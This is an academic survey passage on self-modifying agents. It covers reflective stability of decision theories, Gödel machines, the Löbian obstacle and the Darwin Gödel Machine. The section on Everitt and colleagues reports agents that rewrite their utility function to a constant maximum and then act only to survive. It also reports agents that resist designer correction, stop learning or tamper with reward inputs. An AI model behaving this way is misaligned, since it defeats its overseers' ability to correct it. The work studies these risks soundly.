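An agent that can read its own procedure may also be able to replace it. Replacing a stored theory is an act, so the agent can evaluate it like any other act, using the theory it currently stores. The agent therefore judges each candidate by the theory it may replace, whereas Sjölander's policy-maker scored every theory from outside by one common measure.

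A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would not prefer to change how it makes choices when given the chance. Researchers also say such a theory "tiles", because its properties repeat from one moment of the agent's life to the next, like tiles on a floor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, treat stability as a condition of rationality. In their view, a theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent, and causal decision theory (CDT) fails the condition in Newcomb's problem.

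### The successor a CDT agent chooses

Suppose a CDT agent learns at 7:00 that a 99% accurate predictor will examine it at 8:00 and then fill the boxes. Until 8:00, the agent can write any program into its memory. Like the designer in the first section, it does better by CDT's own standard if it installs a successor that one-boxes, so it replaces itself. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. By committing he means what other philosophers call "binding", which turns the future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding again.

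Now suppose another predictor examined the agent at 6:00 and has already prepared its own pair of boxes. Let *p* be the agent's probability that this predictor's opaque box is full. Nothing the agent writes at 7:00 can change *p*.

| Successor | Value against the 6:00 predictor | Value against the 8:00 predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always two-boxes | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000*p* | $990,000 |
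| One-boxes only if the examination came after 7:00 | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $990,000 |

The successor in the bottom row does best. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* describes this successor, for which the moment of its creation has "magical significance". Any agents it creates also use the date of its creation.

The 6:00 predictor may have foreseen all this, in which case it forecast two-boxing and left the box empty. Even if the agent knows this, it still writes a successor that two-boxes against this predictor, because an edit at 7:00 can't affect what the predictor saw an hour earlier. The LessWrong discussion *can you control the past* counts it as a problem that the new theory still ignores correlations older than the switch. Although FDT agents end up richer, a CDT agent would be willing to install FDT outright only if doing so made every predictor look again, or if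 it expected to meet no forecasts from before the switch.

EDT wouldn't be the best successor either. It suited the designer only because the designer considered no problem besides Newcomb's. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to one-box, starting before the prediction, and one to refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, starting before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first because it makes a full box more likely, but reject the second because it gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 without affecting the cancer. An agent with "EDT" in its slot would one-box, but it would also refrain from smoking and lose that $1,000 pleasure.

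So the interpreter from the first section would need a decision theory that includes a date, and its subjective model would have to record when each predictor gathered its information. Neither requirement arises if Spohn is right that CDT itself favours one-boxing, since the agent would then gain nothing by switching theories in Newcomb's problem.

### What a commitment is worth

An EDT agent one-boxes in the original problem, so it has no reason to replace itself there. In Transparent Newcomb, where the agent sees whether the second box is full before choosing, both EDT and CDT agents two-box. The predictor foresees this 99% of the time, so their average payoff is

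0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $990 + $10,010 = $11,000

(MacDermott and colleagues give the same total, but the formula in their footnote omits the extra $1,000 in the 1% case and comes to $10,990.) Suppose the agent can instead bind itself, before the prediction, to one-box if the box is full, while remaining free to take the $1,000 if it is empty. This policy is worth $990,010, the most of the four compared earlier.

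Before the prediction, either agent would pay up to the difference of $979,010 for the commitment. Once it sees a full box, it would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the commitment.

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, is a harder case. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. After heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. After tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

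A policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Before the toss, a CDT or EDT agent would choose to bind itself to pay, but after heads it would refuse, because paying is then a pure loss. An agent that one-boxes in Transparent Newcomb usually gets a million dollars, whereas an agent that pays Omega after heads loses $10 and would have received the $100 only if the coin had landed tails.

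### Updateless decision theory

An agent would not need to make commitments if it always did what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a theory for such an agent, later called updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent knows its own source code, S, and has an input, X, which contains all its memories and sense data. It considers what would happen if S returned each possible output on X, wherever in the world something computes S or an equivalent program.

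One version of counterfactual mugging is a short program. After heads, the program runs S, which either pays $100 or refuses. After tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would have done after heads, and the agent receives $10,000 if the prediction is that S pays. If the agent starts with $100 and the prediction is accurate, it ends with $5,050 on average if S pays and $100 if S refuses.

The agent can still learn, even though it doesn't condition on its observation. In another of Dai's examples, the agent must state the probability of red before each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The best output for each record of past draws is the proportion of red balls left, which is what an ordinary Bayesian would report.

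UDT comes in two versions. R is the agent's policy, and R(o) is its act after observation o. All expectations use the probabilities the agent had before observing anything.

- UDT 1.0: after o, do the act a with the highest E[U | R(o) = a].
- UDT 1.1: find the policy r with the highest E[U | R = r], then do r(o).

UDT 1.1 has the same formula as updateless EDT in the earlier table. Dai moved to UDT 1.1 in 2010 because agents using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with themselves. In Demski and colleagues' example, an agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is its second turn and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each.

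Suppose the agent's prior treats the two choices as independent and gives probability g to the other choice being green. Under UDT 1.0, green is worth $10g and red is worth $5(1 − g), so the agent presses red if g is below one third. The agent can reason this way on both turns and end up with $5. Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares whole policies and finds that pressing green both times is best. UDT 1.0 can go wrong here only because the agent knows which turn it is on. If the two turns looked identical, a single entry in the policy would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would also pick green.

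### Trusting a later self

Demski and colleagues divide an agent's life into moments, each with a single decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it does not prefer to modify the later moment when given the opportunity. Trust is always relative to a set of possible modifications.

In this formalism, a policy is a list of entries, each pairing an observation with an act. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they force certain entries to take certain values. Each self-modifying act has a look-alike that appears identical to outsiders but changes nothing. If the act is a robot soldering its own circuits, the look-alike is the robot pretending to solder. A policy's *effective policy* is the result of replacing each self-modifying act with its look-alike and writing in the entries that the act would have forced. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

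Their first result needs only a fairness assumption, that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. It follows that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy:

1. Take any self-modifying policy.
2. Its effective policy has the same expected utility, by the fairness assumption.
3. The effective policy contains no self-modification, and the agent could have chosen it directly.

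In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent might rewire itself on Monday so that it has to pay on Tuesday. It could also leave itself unchanged on Monday and pay on Tuesday because UDT 1.1 recommends paying. Both plans have an expected value of $45.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles every entry in one enormous calculation, so it never really has to trust itself at another moment. Realistic agents have to think further when they reach a situation, and a theorem about trust should allow for an earlier self that can't predict what the later self will do.

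A UDT 1.0 agent fits this better because it chooses one entry at a time. But in the button case it may want to modify itself. If it expects to press red on its second turn, it would rather press green now and force the later entry to green, which is worth $10. The second theorem therefore adds a coordination assumption: if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of its acts must also look at least as good when the agent considers that act alone. The proof is by contradiction:

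1. Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying act to every ordinary one.
2. By fairness, the effective policy is exactly as good as the agent's actual policy.
3. By coordination, the effective policy's act after that observation is at least as good as the self-modifying act.
4. That act is an ordinary one, which contradicts step 1.

The authors object that the result depends almost entirely on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes it believes its own decisions are good, and nothing about its procedure justifies that belief.

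The third theorem is meant to do better by having the agent reason about its procedure. It limits each self-modification to one other entry, which can't itself be a self-modification. For example, a modification could force the act b after some other observation.

1. By a finer fairness assumption, modifying is worth the same as using the look-alike in a world where the policy already contains b.
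2. That can't beat the best pair of choices for the two observations.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this best pair if it knows only that its other choice will come from maximising over pairs.
4. It is also certain that maximising over pairs and maximising that choice alone would give the same act there.
5. It already knows that it runs UDT 1.0, which maximises that choice alone. So the modification is worth no more than the best ordinary act now.

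The agent needs to know only how its other self decides, not what it will do. But step 3 is demanding, like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Steps 3 to 5 also require the agent's probabilities to describe themselves, which causes further difficulties. An appendix proves a fourth theorem from slightly different assumptions. One of these, which the button case also violates, is that learning one entry never changes the best choice for another.

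### Entries and stored theories

Demski and colleagues have in mind agents that edit their source code, but for simplicity they model modifications as changes to policy entries. Replacing "CDT" with "FDT" in the interpreter's slot changes only one stored item, but this changes every policy entry on which the two theories disagree. The UDT 1.1 theorem can cover such an edit if someone identifies all the changed entries, but the third theorem can't because it allows only one changed entry. The formalism also leaves out edits that might fail and edits whose effect depends on the current policy.

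The theorems show that the agent has no reason to modify itself, but they don't imply that an explicitly stored theory will survive, because the agent may be indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same. For example, a UDT 1.1 agent could replace its theory with a lookup table that contains the same policy. Its effective policy wouldn't change, so under the fairness assumption the agent would lose nothing.

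### Agents that haven't finished thinking

The second half of *Understanding Trust* concerns agents with limited computing power, which are uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as the agent thinks. The early probabilities can be almost anything, so if an agent asks what it would have committed to before doing any thinking, the answer is basically arbitrary.

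They would like the agent to act as if it had updated on its later thinking unless it has a good reason not to. For example, in a variation on counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Let h be the probability of heads given those tosses.

- If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these same practice tosses, paying is worthwhile when $100(1 − h) > $10h, or when h is below 10/11. The agent should use the evidence.
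- If Omega instead pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the evidence doesn't matter. A policy of paying after any given set of tosses costs at most $10 and adds $50 in expectation, since tails has a probability of one half before any practice tosses.

To apply this to thinking, the agent has to treat its whole belief state as the observation. A sentence describing that state is much longer than any sentence the agent has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend the probabilities to such sentences, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that a stability theorem will follow under further conditions.

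*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that verify a proposed modification before accepting it, and uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct cases where this check fails. It finds a gap between the score used for checking and the real objective, which can't be closed by a better score but only by limits on the computation, such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals. *Understanding Trust* takes the agent's expected utilities as given, so an agent could meet all of the paper's assumptions and still have this problem.

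### Paying agents for how they think

All of these theorems include a fairness assumption, and it is hard to see how any such theorem could do without one. Suppose a predictor gives $1,000,000 to any agent whose slot does not contain "UDT 1.1". An agent that overwrites the slot and then behaves as before earns more than one that only pretends to overwrite it. The two have the same effective policy but different payoffs, so step 2 of the first proof fails, and the agent strictly prefers to replace its theory. Someone could construct the same problem for any theory under which agents value the money.

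*Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* gives a more everyday example, in which your mother will pay for lunch if you modify yourself to be repulsed by eating animals, and she can tell whether you are lying. According to the post, humans are unlikely to get such offers because they can't easily edit their minds or prove that they have done so. AI systems could do both, so they might occasionally get such offers.

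The text-comparing program in the previous section breaks the fairness assumption, because it treats two agents differently if their wording differs, even when they behave identically. An agent whose wording gets worse treatment would have reason to rewrite itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They admit that this definition is hard to make precise. For example, if someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent is always punished. Schwarz objects that a causal theorist can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control.

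### From stability to correctness

A theory can be stable and still be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares mention "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet and so chooses "keep" over "replace". CDT's chosen successor is a more serious example. It seems to be stable because, as Arbital describes it, it passes the date of the switch on to every agent it creates. But two CDT agents with the same beliefs and values would end up with different theories if one got the chance to switch an hour before the other, and it is hard to believe that the correct way to choose depends on when an agent got that chance.

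The opposite inference, that a decision theory is mistaken if it recommends replacing itself, is also open to doubt. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a true theory may tell people not to follow it, or even not to believe it. He called a theory "self-effacing" if it tells everyone to believe some other theory. In one example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but this doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Similarly, a causal theorist can say that one-boxing is irrational even if the agent did well to make itself a one-boxer.

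The best reply is that the drug works by changing how the man thinks, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act gets the same payoffs without being able to bind itself. They cite Christopher Meacham's *Binding and its consequences* (2010) among the proposals that formalise this idea by having the agent choose the best policy instead of the best act. On this view, an agent with a better theory would not need the commitment that CDT agents pay for.

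However, the reply doesn't show that CDT contradicts itself. The agent's two evaluations can both be right, because the edit it considers at 7:00 affects the forecast and the act it considers in front of the boxes doesn't. Stability seems to matter more to a designer than to a philosopher looking for the true criterion. A designer who installs an unstable theory in an agent that can edit itself should expect the agent to replace it.

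### Objections to FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, though they qualify this with "so far as we know". Their main example is mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer doesn't want the secret out either, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

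An agent that would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, an agent that would refuse loses $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in its hand and the knowledge that the blackmailer has made a mistake. It doesn't want to switch to CDT for the occasion, because it reasons that an algorithm that would switch attracts more blackmail. It would pay only if the error rate were above 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average.)

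In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers an agent that can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". The agent is already being blackmailed, so it can no longer avoid blackmail. FDT's defenders reply that agents who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he would compare theories by how well agents do in each problem, however it came about. By that test, CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is better.

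Schwarz also suggests making an agent resist blackmail by changing its utilities. If the agent is proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying, refusing is the right act under CDT. In the interpreter, the designer would edit U and leave "CDT" in the slot. A CDT agent could make the same edit itself before a blackmailer examined it. The edit wouldn't make the agent one-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. They would be easier to arrange for a program that others can copy.

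In Schwarz's Procreation case, an agent knows that having children would make its life miserable. It believes that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The agent values existing, even miserably, and would probably not exist if FDT had recommended against having children. So an agent that follows FDT has children and is miserable. One commenter replied that FDT still comes out ahead because it makes the agent more likely to exist. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. Which agents do better on average depends on whether the average includes people who would never have been born, because among people who exist, the CDT agents are happier.

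MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known counterexample, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but the agent can see that it holds a live bomb, which will kill whoever takes it. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take Right on seeing a bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* adds that the agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

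An agent that follows FDT takes Left and dies. An agent with a policy of taking Left dies with probability 10<sup>−24</sup>, while a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. Left is the better policy unless dying is as bad as losing 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. MacAskill objects that an agent that is certain what each act will bring should take the act with the best result. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* disputes this. The most natural defence is that the agent becomes certain only after an almost impossible error, and that agents who would take Left save $100 in practically every other case.

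A CDT agent that could bind itself before the prediction would commit to taking Left, because the commitment would make a bomb almost impossible. The best successor by CDT's own standard is therefore one that takes Left in Bomb and dies. The theories disagree only about an agent that never had the chance to bind itself. FDT's recommendation to take Left is hard to fault if FDT is a theory of which commitments to make, but it is very hard to accept as advice to someone looking at the bomb.

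MacAskill also objects that FDT relies on facts about which other systems run an algorithm similar to the agent's, and that no crisp facts of this kind exist. The stability theorems don't depend on whether such facts exist, because both versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust* condition on the agent's acts or policy and so use only the correlations in its prior. But anyone who rejects FDT's answer in Bomb will have the same complaint about UDT 1.1, which also favours taking Left.

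## Rewriting the stored procedure

A CDT agent that would gain by replacing its theory also needs a way to make the change. Overwriting the interpreter's slot changes which theory the agent applies, but not the routine that reads the slot. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design with no such fixed routine. A Gödel machine stores all its software as data in its own memory and can rewrite any of it, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

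### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine's state, s, is everything in its memory, including a clock, the inputs and outputs, and the program p. At the start, p has two parts. A problem solver, e, chooses acts in the environment and can use any standard learning method. A proof searcher looks for improvements to p. The state also has room for a candidate rewrite, switchprog, and a bit, switchbit, which stays at 0 until the machine decides to run the candidate.

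The proof searcher reasons from a set of axioms, A, which p also contains. The axioms cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the state
- the initial state, including p itself
- the environment, as far as the designer knows how it responds
- rewards and costs, including the cost of computing
- arithmetic and probability
- the utility function u

The usual utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

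u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here Env is the state of the environment. Because computing uses resources, u already accounts for the time spent searching for proofs. The machine avoids the regress of deciding how to decide by starting to search, although it may later prove that it should stop.

### One rewrite from start to finish

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, e begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in an environment where pressing a lever over and over earns the maximum reward. A useful rewrite would interrupt the set-up and start pressing. The machine could find and carry out this rewrite as follows:

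1. The proof searcher runs a small program called a proof technique, which can read any part of the state and write in a scratch area.
2. The technique writes the new code in the scratch area and copies it into switchprog.
3. It builds a proof line by line. Each new line is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a record of what some part of the memory contained at a certain time. No instruction can add an invalid line.
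4. The proof ends with a "target theorem", which says that running switchprog at a certain time t is better than carrying on with p.
5. An instruction called check() recognises the target theorem and makes sure that t hasn't passed. It then sets switchbit to 1, waits until just after t and hands control to switchprog.
6. Switchprog rewrites p. It can overwrite the proof searcher and the axioms, but not parts of the memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

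The searcher divides its time among techniques according to their initial probabilities, so if the right technique has probability P, the search takes at most about 1/P times as long as running that technique alone. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because 1/P doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. But if the right technique is a sequence of 20 instructions from a set of 10, P is 10<sup>−20</sup>, so a proof that takes a second to write could take trillions of years to find. The machine could reduce this slowdown by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite was useful.

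### What the optimality theorem covers

The target theorem has this form:

```
u[s(t) with switchbit = 1, Env(t)] > u[s(t) with switchbit = 0, Env(t)]
```

Leaving switchbit at 0 means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose the current candidate is worth 70, and the searcher would soon find one worth 90, but searching for it would lose 10. Waiting is then worth 80, so the machine can't prove the target theorem for the current candidate unless its axioms are wrong.

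Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows directly. If A is consistent, then whenever the machine runs a candidate after proving the target theorem, running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The result is relative to:

- the utility function u
- the axioms A, including whatever they assume about the environment
- the original searcher, because the alternatives are the ones it would go on to find
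- the machine's remaining time and memory

A much better program that the searcher would never reach doesn't count against the rewrite. Consistency also seems too weak an assumption, because consistent axioms can describe the wrong environment. The machine could then prove that a rewrite is useful when it is harmful. The conclusion holds only if the target theorem is true as well as provable.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Schmidhuber accepts that a machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and that in some environments no target theorem is provable. In those environments, the machine runs its original problem solver for its whole lifetime.

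### What the machine could revise

A Gödel machine can change far more of itself than the interpreter can, but it starts with a standard for approving changes.

| Part | Original version | When the machine can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for choosing acts | e | When it proves the change raises u |
| Procedure for finding improvements | Proof searcher | When it proves the change raises u |
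| Subjective model | Environment axioms | When it proves the change raises u, for instance by adding theorems that follow from the old axioms |
| Standard of value | u | When the new one is provably better by the old one |
| Test for approving rewrites | Target theorem | When the new one is provably better by the old one |

The machine might adopt a different utility function if, say, someone paid it to. It might also delete its proof searcher if a simple routine earned the maximum reward, after which it could no longer revise anything else. In both cases the change scores well under the old utility function.

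The target theorem also settles whether to count correlations between the rewrite and what is already in the environment, such as the contents of a predictor's boxes, which decision theories disagree about. It ignores them, as the do-operator does, because it compares two values of switchbit using the same Env(t) on both sides.

A Gödel machine would therefore choose the same kind of successor as the CDT agent in the previous section, one that one-boxes only if the predictor examined it after the switch. Even if its problem solver started out with EDT, the machine would still evaluate any replacement by the causal standard in the target theorem.

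A designer could write a different standard, since Schmidhuber allows any utility function that someone can formalise, including one that ranks rewrites by their worst outcome. But the machine needs some standard before it can approve its first rewrite, and it can't discover that this standard was mistaken. A philosophical argument for EDT wouldn't make it switch unless the argument led to a proof that switching raises u. An agent that stores credences in several theories, by contrast, can change those credences in response to a good argument.

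Replacing the bit protects the machine from the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. Those proofs relied on an "if" statement that was true only because the agent never did the act. The target theorem instead gives the utility of a modified state, and that utility can have a sensible value even if the machine is certain to leave the bit alone.

### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber says that proving a target theorem shows that a rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. A machine that replaces its proof searcher must therefore prove something about what the new searcher will do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identify a limit on such proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

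In their basic case, an agent performs an act only if it can prove, in some theory T, that the act achieves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The obvious proof that this is safe has three lines:

1. The successor performs an act only if T proves that the act achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does achieves the goal.

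The agent can prove the first line by reading the successor's code. The second requires T to prove "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P about the successor's acts. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only when it can already prove P. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's possible acts in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can handle situations the agent hasn't worked out.

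An agent that keeps its current program is in the same position, because its later self also acts on proofs in T. It may find good proofs for as long as it runs without being able to prove in general that acting on them is safe.

The obstacle doesn't rule out every rewrite. In the lever example, the new routine earns the maximum reward, so the machine can prove, without trusting any future proofs, that nothing would do better. Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. This looks harder in light of Löb's theorem, because finding proofs sooner helps only if it is good to act on them, and the machine can't establish that by the obvious proof. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds because it applies only to rewrites whose usefulness the machine has proved.

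### Partial escapes

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T<sub>0</sub> be Peano arithmetic, let T<sub>1</sub> add the assumption that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>99</sub>, but after a hundred steps the last successor can't approve another. Extending the numbering into the transfinite ordinals doesn't help, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

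Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two ways to avoid running out of theories. One is an infinite sequence in which each theory trusts the next if its own position meets some condition. For position n, the condition might be that n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each theory can prove the condition for its own position, but none can prove it for every position. The agents never reach a last theory, but it is hard to see why their trust should depend on this condition.

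In the other approach, every agent uses the same theory, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified finite number. An agent shows that its plan is safe for κ steps and trusts its successor for κ − 1. The agents can all have the same program, but each can guarantee safety only for that unspecified number of steps.

An agent that trusts its successors too easily faces another difficulty, which Yudkowsky calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button eventually, and any day will do. If it can prove that its successor will make sure someone presses the button, it can leave the job until tomorrow. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

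Probabilistic reasoning avoids the problem in a different way, because the agent no longer needs to be certain that its theory is right. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a system can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, for example, it can be certain that this probability is between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The margin can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

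If all of an agent's successors use the same decision theory, doubt about that theory doesn't grow with the length of the chain, because they all share the same doubt. Hardware faults and programming errors still accumulate. If each successor had an independent 1% chance of such an error, a chain of 100 would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding them all.

Schmidhuber also thinks probabilistic machines may be the most realistic kind, because all physical hardware makes errors. He notes that if a prediction with a probability below 1 fails, the failure doesn't contradict the axioms. This makes the machine more tolerant of surprises, but it doesn't determine how far the machine should trust its own future proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer only a crude extension of their results to expected utility, and leave open what rule a self-modifying probabilistic agent should use. Demski and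 colleagues' theorems about trust, in the previous section, are a later attempt to answer this question.

### Three ways to value the future

An agent that could foresee the result of every rewrite would still need to decide how to evaluate those results. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of doing this.

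In their model, every action has two parts, an act in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will use next. An agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing the one it already has. It chooses a policy by name, much as the interpreter stores a theory's name, and the name could be the text of a program. Some policies can't have names, because a policy's output includes the next policy, and there are always more ways of choosing outputs than there are outputs.

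Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. An agent that learns may respond differently to the same observation on different days, but it can still be following a single policy that maps its whole history to an act.

The three types of agent differ in which utility function they use to judge the future and in whether they expect a rewrite to change their behaviour:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
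- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy will go on choosing its acts.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts what its future policy will really do.

Everitt and colleagues' example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug allows it to submit a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the agent makes the same chess move now whether or not it submits the command. Suppose also that it earns an average of 0.5 per step by playing properly and would earn 0.1 per step if it stopped trying to win.

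| Agent | Value of leaving itself unchanged | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Ignorant | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 |
| Realistic | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for this agent, whatever has happened so far. In the worst case, the rewritten agent acts only to survive and keep receiving its meaningless score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it could damage itself by accident. Both agents can perform arbitrarily badly as measured by their original utility functions.

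The realistic agent does not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose acts that are just as good by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that rewrites itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties in any way, so a realistic agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. A Gödel machine is a realistic agent in this respect, because it uses its current utility function to judge what the rewritten program will do.

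Everitt and colleagues don't consider realistic agents entirely safe. If the original utility function is wrong, such an agent will resist correction by its designers. If the designers want its utility function to change as it learns, it will have an incentive to stop learning. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. And the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to receive rewards without winning, since this changes the input to the utility function and not the function itself.

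The theorem assumes that the agent can make any modification and knows the effects of each one. It also assumes that what the agent observes depends on its acts in the world and not on its modifications. The second assumption excludes Newcomb's predictor, who looks at the agent's program before filling the boxes. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the CDT agent's decision to replace itself before a predictor examines it.

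### Testing instead of proof

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build a Gödel machine until powerful language model agents arrived. The systems that followed mostly replaced proof with testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, an extra tool may help one language model but hinder another, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

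Their system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix and write software. This first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Since the agent is itself software, improving it is also a coding task. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
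2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents. A Gödel machine would have to prove that such a change was worthwhile before making it.

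The main tests were SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) made all the modifications and ran the agents on SWE-bench, while o3-mini ran them on Polyglot. The original agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot test, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

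To check whether the changes helped more widely, Zhang and colleagues gave the best agents a different language model or a different test:

| What they changed | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

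The DGM also did better than two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder.

Tests give weaker assurance than proofs. During the search, the best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks but 30.7% on the full set. A score from 50 tasks can easily be off by seven percentage points, and picking the highest of many such scores tends to select lucky ones. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem on SWE-bench by testing the strongest agents on 200 tasks.

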